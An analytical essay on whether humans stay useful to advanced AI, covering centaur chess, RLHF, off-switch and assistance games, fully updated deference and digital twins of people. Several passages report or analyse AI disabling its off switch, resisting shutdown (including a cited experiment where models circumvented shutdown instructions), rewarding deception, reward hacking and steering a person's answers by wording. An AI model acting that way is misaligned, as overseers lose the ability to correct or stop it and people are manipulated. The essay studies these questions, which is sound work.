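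*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs, teams of people and chess programs, consistently took the top places in freestyle chess tournaments, even though programs were already stronger than any human. Their advantage is less clear when their moves are graded. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 highest rates of choosing the later program's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors.

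The Marginal Revolution blog post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) noted that the human's job was usually to decide which program to trust when several disagreed. People also prepared openings and decided which positions deserved more computing time, so they often contributed something other than better chess.

By 2014 the human contribution was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), a report by the tournament's director, gives the score between centaurs and unaided programs after 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs led by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They had played White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their wins came in those games. If both sides had played White equally often and scored at the same rates with each color, the centaurs would have taken about 54% of the points. One private program on powerful hardware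 had won four games against centaurs and lost four. A human-led team still won the event (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

People kept an edge for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use computers. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a new twelfth move that both people and programs had overlooked. The move seemed at first to lose a piece, and the win became clear only several moves later. Edwards later won the 32nd world championship, but with a margin of only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. Edwards blames the narrow margin on the arrival of programs based on neural networks, which left people little to find that the programs had missed.

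The next world championship final ended in August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins only because one of the players had died, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). Ten people shared the title. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the human half of each team no longer affected the result. Every player had access to strong programs, so no team was tested against a computer playing alone. Games between near-perfect players may also end in draws anyway, which would hide any small improvement a person made.

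There is no clear date when people stopped being useful in chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorted 84 recent lines of chess research and found that human–AI collaboration was one of the less explored subjects, so the evidence for later years comes mainly from tournament results. People no longer even choose between programs. Marginal Revolution reports that the choice matters again, because the leading programs now work on quite different principles, but that another program makes it.

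A forum post by avturchin (2018), *Gwern about centaurs*, reports the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful human-machine pairing would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. Freestyle chess roughly fits, since the human lead was already small nine years after the first big tournament, but correspondence chess took longer.

The gap between people and AI has closed faster in forecasting. In spring 2025, professional forecasters led the best AI systems by 20 points per question in a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). These comparisons don't measure how well people and AI would forecast together. The image experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a mixed team has its best chance of beating two people or two machines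 when people and AI are about equally accurate. If AI forecasts keep improving at this rate, the two may not stay that close for long.

### Who has the last word

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The centaurs worked the same way. If people advised a superintelligent AI, they would give the input and the AI would make the final decision.

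Many of the losses in these experiments come from people misusing an AI's advice. The experiments are therefore good evidence against letting people overrule a stronger AI if accuracy is all that matters, but much weaker evidence about whether those people knew anything useful. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, an AI that made the final decision could have ignored the human guesses and kept its 73% accuracy.

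Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment comes closer to making people advisers, because the AI's confidence determined when workers had a say. But once the system had passed them a sentence, their vote decided the answer, and the AI did not weigh it against its own.

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested an arrangement in which the weaker partner never made the final decision. They paired Maia, a chess program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions. Each team played 1,000 games against another program, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

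When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, Maia alone took 40% of the points and Leela 35%. With a strong chess program as manager, the team took up to 50%. A manager that had learned from the results of past games which positions suited each partner took 54%, even though it was not given the suggested moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein also tried an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent and play out each suggestion to the end of the game, and it took 80%.

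They then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions and gave the teams tougher opponents to match. Both ordinary managers still did better than Leela alone when the gap between the partners was smallest, but neither did at the larger gaps. The oracle still found considerable gains there, mostly by using Maia's suggestions sparingly. Even a much weaker player sometimes suggested the move that would have led to a better result, but the ordinary managers could not identify those suggestions well enough to benefit.

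A superintelligent AI might be a better manager than either of these programs, and a human adviser could help it more than Maia could. Maia only offered moves, but a person can also give reasons that the AI can check. One reader of Gwern's prediction objected to generalising from a game with limited options and full information. Maia and Leela both saw the whole board, so their games cannot measure the value of a fact that only the adviser has, such as the colour of the water in somebody's kitchen.

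## Would an AI need people to tell it what they want?

Even a superintelligence might always have to ask people what they want, for example, whether the resident would rather have water pressure or a smaller bill. If only people can supply that kind of information, they will have something to tell an AI however capable it becomes.

Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, two business scholars at King's College London, argue in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity* that AI will eventually replace every job, and that "human feedback provider" will be the last to go. They imagine an AI that works out how much salt to put in each bite of a meal to keep someone healthy and happy. To optimise life that finely, it would have to run regular experiments on individuals, possibly in simulated realities. Someone in such an experiment is closer to a research subject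 than an adviser. Tuncdogan and Acar expect even this job to end, because a computer that understood people completely could do anything people can do.

Some commentators expect people to spend their working lives keeping AI on task. People now check an AI's work both for mistakes and for whether it is what they asked for. As mistakes become rarer, more of the checking is about what they wanted. A second AI could do some of this checking, but it might also misunderstand what they wanted.

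Jain and colleagues go further, claiming that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI in a set of cases defined by human preferences. They add that human values keep changing, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

If a preference is defined as whatever the resident would choose today, then her choice today cannot be wrong. But the AI may need to know what she will choose next year, what she would choose if she understood the plan, or which choice would leave her better off, and she can be wrong about all of these. She isn't necessarily the best judge of these facts just because they are about her, and an AI might even predict her answer before she gives it.

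### The feedback job today

AI companies already pay people to do a version of this job. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers from a model and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and its variants as part of the dominant way to train general AI assistants. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) still calls human feedback the dominant approach.

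Developers also use AI raters. In a method called constitutional AI, people write a set of rules and an AI judges answers against them. Jain and colleagues note that people still help train AI raters and evaluate the models. Even in their fact-checking experiment, more careful human raters decided which answers counted as correct. Jain and colleagues expect such reference answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. They give no figures for how developers split rating work between people and AI, so it is hard to tell how quickly the human share is shrinking.

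The ratings people give AI answers, which are now used to train models, are an imperfect guide to what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters can mistake an unhelpful answer for a good one, which rewards models for deceiving them. Training a model to earn a high rating for each individual reply also discourages it from asking what the user meant. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* adds that ratings are noisy and inconsistent, and that a model trained to treat them as the truth will find ways to score well without doing what people want. It proposes giving ratings less weight when raters disagree.

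### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and an AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a definition of the problem of aligning an AI with human values. The reward at each step depends on the state of the world, the actions of both the human and the AI, and the human's goal, which the AI has to estimate from what the human does. A high rating from the human is evidence about the goal, rather than the reward itself, so the AI earns no reward merely by tricking someone into giving it a high rating.

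For years, researchers could solve these games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, an AI helps someone build a house, but the AI can't see the plan. A simulated player working alone completed 71% of the house using 200 building actions. With the AI's help, the player completed 80% using 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with the AI, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

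The AI learned from what the players did, without asking them questions. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and broke the other extra blocks. It could dig a foundation knowing little about the finished house, but it needed specific information to add the final decorations. An assistant like this depends on people for information about their goals, though they may never notice they are giving advice.

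### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same researchers used a simpler assistance game to study when an AI would let a person overrule it. The AI is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the AI off. Switching off is worth zero.

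Suppose the person always allows good actions and always stops bad ones. The AI's options are then worth:

Acting at once = E(U)

Switching off = 0

Asking = E(max(U, 0))

The quantity max(U, 0) is *U* when the action is good and zero when it is bad. It is never less than *U* or zero, so asking is never worse than either alternative. If the AI thinks the action could be good or bad, asking is strictly better. The advantage of asking is the value of information, since the AI learns from the person's decision whether *U* is positive.

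For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking a perfectly reliable person first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it is bad. The AI should therefore ask first and leave its off switch enabled.

Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, they allow 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is still better than acting alone. But if the AI is 95% sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and asking that person is worth only 8.5, so the AI acts without asking.

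| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect human | Ask a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If *p* is the probability that the action is good and *e* is the person's error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p − e). Acting is better when 1 − p is smaller than *e*, that is, when the AI is less likely to be wrong than the person. Even if the person never makes mistakes, the gain from asking shrinks from 4 to 0.1 over the range in the table, so a small downside to asking would be enough to make the AI stop asking.

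Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 10% of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 1% of the time when the stakes are 20. The AI should then keep asking about the higher-stakes decision until it is almost 99% sure. This would preserve a human role in the most serious choices, but people do not always judge important questions better than trivial ones, especially when the important ones are harder.

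A designer could try to keep the AI asking by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the AI less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. They also give a case where no one would want the AI to ask: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

### Obeying less as it learns

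The off-switch game takes the AI's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies an AI that learns about a person from that person's orders. In the paper's simulations, a robot receives an order at each step and chooses among ten actions. The person cares about ten features of the outcome, and the robot tries to infer how much weight the person gives each one.

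The robot obeys less as it learns what the person wants. If its model of the person is sound, it ends up following an order only when the order is the best available action, and it does better for the person than a robot that always obeys. The worse the person's orders are, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the robot takes longer to reach it because poor orders are also poor evidence of what the person wants.

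When Milli and colleagues left some of the features a person cared about out of a robot's model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose an AI's model of the town includes water pressure, price and reliability, but not the old trees in the park. If residents ordered it to route the new main around the park, the order would look like an expensive mistake to the AI.

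Including irrelevant features was much safer, since it made the robot more obedient and still let it eventually learn what the person wanted. Milli and colleagues also tested a way to detect missing features. The robot obeyed its first ten orders no matter what, and tracked how often it would have chosen to follow them. A robot with a good model should almost always choose to follow a person's first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing a feature and that it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience in the meantime.

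The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, someone wants to delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the two are equally likely. The AI has code that works on only one of them, and only the AI knows which.

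| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Her computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks for permission, the human's best policy is to agree only when she has the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The human is perfectly rational, but she has to decide without knowing what the code is.

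If she could tell the AI which system she has, it would run the code only when the code works, for an average of 2. She would then be more useful as an adviser than as the person who gives permission. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. They also prove that an AI that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

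### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the worked example, asking someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. An AI that kept itself running and discovered the truth another way would get 6, minus whatever it lost by finding out. If it lost less than 1, it would prefer not to ask.

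Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI is fully updated when it has learned everything it can about what people want, and so has no further reason to defer to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that has wrongly concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. Because it doesn't know the colour, the AI asks people instead of letting them switch it off. They say red, and it makes red paperclips, so people aren't saved even though their advice was accurate and the AI followed it.

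Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, replied that the AI in this story must have started by giving zero probability to what people really want. An AI that kept all possibilities open would act cautiously, observe more and ask permission. Russell also argued that if the AI's final estimate of what people want were only slightly wrong, they would probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

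Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when more is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. Nobody knows how to write a learning rule that would reliably bring it close enough to human values by then, and an AI that foresaw this point could start resisting shutdown before reaching it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could be permanently mistaken about what humans want. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot's model lacked some features, and no number of orders would teach the robot about them, which shows how a mild version of this problem could arise.

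Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how dangerous this would be, but on either view an AI has less reason to consult people as it learns more about them. If it learns what they want, it can serve them well without asking. But if it gets their wants wrong, they will still want to stop it, and by then it may see no reason to let them.

Later researchers have tried to make an AI defer for reasons other than uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already tries to serve a human's preferences, and that building such an AI is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to make an AI with any goal accept shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obedience to commands above the AI's task, so that success at the task can never outweigh a command. It also proves that an AI can accept human control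 without producing good results, and vice versa.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also gives shutdown commands absolute priority. It cites an experiment in which several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction to finish a task. An absolute shutdown rule would keep people in charge as principals whether or not their commands improved the outcome.

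### Do people know what they want?

Assistance games assume that a person has a consistent goal for the AI to discover. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* questions this assumption. An AI that inferred goals from behavior could wrongly conclude that the essay's author, who spent a day rewriting it and cursing at the keyboard, likes deleting paragraphs and cursing. People also want things without wanting the consequences, and may like a proposal under one name and hate it under another.

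Sometimes people cannot rank two options. A resident might be unable to say whether a lower water bill is worth losing the trees where her children play. Benavoli and colleagues point out that human-feedback training usually makes people choose anyway. If she cannot rank the options, she may choose differently each time, and an AI that assumes she has a consistent ranking will treat the variation as mistakes. In the off-switch example, choosing at random looks like an error rate of 50%, so the AI would stop asking her as soon as it slightly favoured either option.

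Asking people more questions will not always help. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a home assistant that has too little information about its user from one whose user has no settled preference. An assistant that doesn't know whether someone likes the blinds closed in the afternoon can ask. If the person closes them on some days and not others for no discernible reason, the assistant should stop looking for a rule and perhaps pick whichever option is easier to reverse.

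An and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. An AI might know exactly what every household on a street wants and find that their wishes conflict. It wouldn't need more information about their preferences, but somebody would still have to decide whose wishes prevail.

People are more likely to remain useful if their preferences change. Suppose the AI is 95% sure of what the resident wants, but there is a 10% chance each year that her preference reverses. If it learns nothing else for a year, its confidence falls to 86%. With the same stakes as before, acting at once is then worth 7.2, while asking her is worth 7.6 if she errs 10% of the time, so the AI should ask again. It could need to keep asking indefinitely, unless it can predict the change or detect it in her behaviour.

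The AI might also cause the change. It could ask the resident whether she would accept weaker pressure for a smaller bill, or whether she would pay extra to keep the pressure she has. Both questions describe the same choice, but she might answer them differently, so an AI that can predict the effect of the wording can partly choose her answer. Assistance games do not fully remove this risk. Garber and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that when people cannot see everything, an AI may have a reason to interfere with what they observe, even if it shares their goal.

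The AI learns very little from an answer it has steered. But if the resident had no preference before anyone asked, she can form one when asked a fair question. Her answer is a decision rather than a report of something the AI could have discovered elsewhere. This is a good reason to keep asking people, but it supports their role as principals more than their role as advisers.

### Knowing what an experience is like

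People may also know something about their own lives that an AI could never learn by observing them. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain, joy and love, and that these feelings are necessary for understanding the consequences of an action. On this view, an AI could describe suffering in great detail but never fully understand why it matters. Stewart concludes that people should keep the leading role, even if AI outperforms them on almost every measure.

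Two philosophical thought experiments make the idea more precise. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that a complete scientific account of a bat's brain and behaviour would not tell us what it is like to be a bat, because bats perceive the world by echolocation and we do not. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like.

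Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns a new fact, gains an ability such as imagining or recognising red, or comes to know an old fact in a new way. Jackson later rejected his original conclusion that physical science leaves something out. It is also an open question whether an AI could have experiences of its own. Stewart says that nobody can manufacture or simulate a central nervous system, but the paper's evidence is mainly descriptions of how strongly people feel things, which do not show that only biology can produce feelings.

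Even if an AI cannot know what pain is like, human advice might not fill the gap. People can pass on only what they can put into words, and the AI may be able to learn that from what other people have said and written. Jackson's original view makes the difficulty worse, because it held that the felt quality of an experience has no effect on the physical world. On that view, the feeling could not even cause someone to describe it.

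A person with the relevant experience can still usefully compare options for an AI. Someone with chronic back pain might tell it that a dull ache all day is worse than a sharp pain for an hour. The AI can use that to choose a treatment without having felt either, just as a doctor can. If judging the options requires feeling the pain, advice might not be enough, and the patient would have to choose.

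## Could an AI model of a person give the advice instead?

If an AI needs to know which pain a patient would rather have, it might predict her answer instead of asking her. It could do the same with the resident at the end of the water main and never ring her doorbell. The case for replacing human advisers with models of them has three premises:

1. Advice is useful only for its content.
2. An AI can predict that content.
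3. Predicting it costs less than asking.

If all three are true, asking people is pointless.

Prediction works least well for facts that nobody has recorded. A model of the resident can't turn on her tap, and her past answers to other questions won't reveal that her water runs brown. Predicting opinions and preferences is more promising, and most of the research is about that.

### How well AI predicts a particular person

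In 2024 researchers interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later, according to the researchers' summary, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Stanford HAI). *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the same scoring method, which divides the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of 1 means the model predicts a person's answers as well as that person's earlier answers do.

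The team revised the study in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5. The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), tests models of 1,052 people on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes. Given only a few demographic facts about each person, a model predicted their answers correctly 60.4% of the time. Given the person's interview and answers to other surveys, it was correct 72.8% of the time. Participants gave the same answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the model's accuracy was about 92% of their own consistency.

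The model agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time, so it was not just giving typical answers. But it did not always have to predict much, because the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

The model was much worse at predicting how people played economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Assuming that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues blame the model's tendency to choose as a rational, money-maximising player would.

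### The same questions, or new ones

A digital twin is an AI model of a specific person, meant to answer new questions as that person would. Many studies use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. In an early test, twins built from it matched people's answers 88% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

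The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 means that every answer matches exactly. A model given only 14 demographic facts about the person scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins therefore predicted poorly who would answer higher or lower than other people.

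Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were too similar to one another, relied on demographic stereotypes, and were less accurate for people with less education or income. The twins were more favourable to technology than the people they represented. They also showed knowledge those people lacked, for example by correctly answering factual questions that the people got wrong. This last problem could persist in a superintelligent AI, which would have to predict the mistakes of someone with far less knowledge.

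Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well while capturing little that is specific to its human. Suppose people in a town rate a plan for weaker pressure and smaller bills at 60 out of 100 on average, and the resident rates it at 35. A model that predicts 60 for everybody will often be fairly close, but it misses how her view differs from other people's. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average of other people's answers to the same question was more accurate than using the AI model. On Twin-2K-500, the average scored 75.6 and the twins 72.7.

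Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used the two sets of answers to break down the differences between people's answers and the average.

| What makes an answer differ from the average | Share of the variation | How much of that share the twins predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The person tends to answer higher or lower on everything | 6.4% | About a third |
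| The person has a stable reaction to this particular question | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| The answer changes from one occasion to the next | 38.8% | None, because it is noise |

A person's own earlier answer to the same question predicted 58% of the stable, question-specific part. The twins recovered about a quarter of it on ten questions about support for policies, but almost none on the other questions. Longer descriptions of each person helped a little. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, and training two of the models on human answers made them worse at this.

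These results are hard to compare directly with Park and colleagues' 72.8%, because Ahn and colleagues mostly tested older models and their questions were often further from anything the person had said before. Two other studies fit the same pattern. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions on personality questionnaires, found that models with a low average error often made nearly the same predictions they would make for anyone. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) had a program learn which parts of a person's survey history matter for a task. This raised exact accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. The gain held for new people and new products, but only within one kind of question, about prices.

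A much better AI could probably learn more from the same records. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to them, training it on other people's answers to each question. It explained about three times as much of the variation in Twin-2K-500 as the twins did. But the twins didn't have those answers, which had to be collected by asking people.

Noise in people's answers limits how much we can learn by asking them, as well as how accurately a model can predict what they'll say. If 61.2% of the variation in answers is stable and the rest depends on things like mood or a misread question, a single answer has a correlation of about 0.78 (the square root of 0.612) with the person's stable view. A model that captured the whole stable part would be a better guide to the resident's view than asking her once. No current model comes close to that, but these experiments don't rule it out.

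### Predicting a town

Sometimes the AI needs only an average, for example to decide whether most of the town would accept weaker pressure. The twins are better at this, but Peng and colleagues calculate that the error in the twins' average answer was about what you would expect from asking ten people.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked how many human answers digital twins could replace. In one of their 12 tests, the wording of a choice changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations on average, and the twins' by 0.94. But after removing the effect of the wording, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003. The twins roughly matched the average effect but gave almost no indication of which people would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same wording.

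This matters because a twin can make an estimate more precise only if it predicts those individual differences. With an unlimited supply of twins, the largest possible saving depends on the correlation, *ρ*:

Largest possible reduction in variance = ρ²

The strongest correlation in the 12 tests was 0.26, which would reduce the number of people a study needs by 6.7%. Halving the number of people would require a correlation of about 0.71. Wang and colleagues also simulated studies that had only 90% of their planned participants. Using the twins never made up for the missing 10% in 500 simulations of each test.

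They then tried questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing someone's party should help a lot. The average correlation rose from 0.19 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.22 with GPT-5.4, and fell slightly between two versions of Qwen. Newer models were closer to the human averages in every case. So far, then, models have improved more at predicting group averages than at predicting individuals.

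### What a model costs

Most of these models can be built only after asking the person many questions. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. The people modeled in Twin-2K-500 spent an average of 145 minutes answering questions. If the AI has only one question for the resident, it makes no sense to interview her for two hours to predict her answer.

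A model makes more sense if the AI has hundreds of questions, or if the records already exist. Less material may also be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview. *Synthetic Personalities* noted in June 2026 that nobody had published twins built from the mixed customer and survey records that companies already hold. An AI with good access to such records might not need to ask the resident anything first.

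An AI model of a person would still need real people's answers to check its predictions. On the party questions, GPT-5.4's estimates initially differed from the human results by 26 points on average. Correcting them with 25 people's answers reduced the gap to 15 points, and using 500 people's answers reduced it to less than 4.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a compromise in which a twin answered survey questions when it was more than 75% confident and otherwise asked the person. The twin answered 51% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.22 for its predictions on all the questions. An error of almost one point may be acceptable in a survey about shopping, but it could easily reverse a close decision.

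### Humans consulting HCH

A model could also predict what someone would think after much more time and help than any real person gets. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was an early proposal to set an AI's goals using such predictions. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would work out the right values, instead of listing them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano did not consider his proposal an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precise goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to a terrible outcome.

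A later version is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a hypothetical machine that answers any question from its user, Hugh, exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The imaginary Hugh can therefore consult another imaginary Hugh, who can consult another. One reader gave the example of a theorem that Hugh can't prove alone but could prove with three smaller results. He asks an imaginary Hugh for each result, and each of them can split up his own task in the same way before returning an answer.

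Another reader asked what ten levels of copies could achieve if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. That would be about 1.1 billion copies doing three million years of thinking in total. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. The reader doubted this because nobody could become fluent in calculus in one day.

HCH is supposed to guide a superintelligent AI by what Hugh would want if he had thought about it properly, even on questions that the real Hugh could never work through. It isn't supposed to make the AI cleverer. In practice the AI would have to predict Hugh's answers, and Christiano points out that the result can't be more capable than the system making the predictions.

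The definition may not determine a single answer. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it. A reader also imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever hears it into repeating it, and such an answer would be consistent at every level of the tree. Christiano agreed that several solutions can exist unless the questions eventually run out, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

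Such a large tree might also give a bad answer even if everyone in it means well. A billion decent people, each doing one small step of a calculation, can produce a result that none of them understands or approves of. Errors in prediction would make this worse. If an answer depends on ten smaller ones, and each has a 95% chance of matching what Hugh would really say, the chance that all ten match is only about 60%. The errors may also be systematic. An imaginary Hugh who is as hyper-rational as today's digital twins might approve of things that would appall the real Hugh.

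Christiano's hopes for HCH also assume that Hugh is prudent and wise. Even a wise Hugh might not accept the tree's conclusions, since he did none of the thinking himself. An AI could instead protect people, keep their options open and wait while they work out what they want. This would be much slower, but the AI would be acting on views that people actually hold.

### Advice from invented minds

A superintelligence could get a second opinion from an AI that isn't modeled on any person. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the value of diverse perspectives doesn't guarantee that human input will always be valuable, because a superintelligence could design AI minds that are far more diverse than people and use much less energy.

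In image experiments with existing AI models, Steyvers and colleagues found that two models shared more of their errors than a person and a model did, so the person was the more independent adviser. But nobody had designed those models to differ from one another. A superintelligence could deliberately design models that do, and could test which differences were useful. It would need those tests because an adviser that answers at random also differs from everyone else.

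Yudkowsky and Soares argue well against the idea that a human perspective is valuable simply for being different. But their argument doesn't apply to what the resident has seen or what she wants. The opinions of a thousand invented minds about water pressure wouldn't be evidence about her water pressure.

### Are people too complex to model?

The online essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that no AI could ever model people well enough to do without them. It relies partly on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given piece of data. If a human life has no description shorter than itself, then only the life itself captures everything about it. The essay adds that the only way to learn how some processes turn out is to let them run. Others are extremely sensitive to small disturbances. To predict the ninth collision on a billiard table, you would have to allow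 for the gravity of a person standing beside it. The essay concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would preserve humanity to study it.

Even if people are this complex, an AI rarely needs to know everything about them to predict their answers, just as a forecaster can predict rain without tracking every drop. Whether the resident would accept a smaller bill is a yes-or-no question, and her answer may depend on a few stable facts about her. The essay accepts that rough models are good enough for routine matters, but warns that a small innovation or cultural shift could make their predictions wrong. That risk is a sensible reason to keep checking the predictions against real people.

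An AI's inability to predict what a person will do doesn't mean that people can give reliable advice about it. If what the resident does next year depends on tiny disturbances, she can't foresee it any better than the AI can, and her advice about it will be unreliable too. An AI could also learn about unpredictable people by watching them, without asking for their opinions.

One reader replied that, by the same argument, an AI devoted to learning should turn people's atoms into computers for calculating pi, because the only way to know more digits is to keep computing them. The essay's author answered that such an AI would prefer to study more complex things. Another reader objected that the AI could create things more interesting than humanity. The complexity argument shows that models of people will be imperfect, but an AI needs people only if those imperfections matter to it and people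 are the best way to correct them.

The essay also borrows a problem from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation detailed enough to predict someone accurately might itself be conscious, and switching it off might amount to killing someone. An AI that cared about this could find it morally much better to ask the resident directly. If it ran the simulation anyway, it would still be getting advice from a person of a sort, and HCH with perfect copies could involve a billion of them.

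### What an accurate prediction leaves out

Even if the AI knows for certain that the resident would let it dig up her garden, she hasn't yet given it permission. Similarly, a surgeon who is sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask first, because consent is something the patient gives and can take back. The first premise, that only the content matters, may be true of advice but is false of permission.

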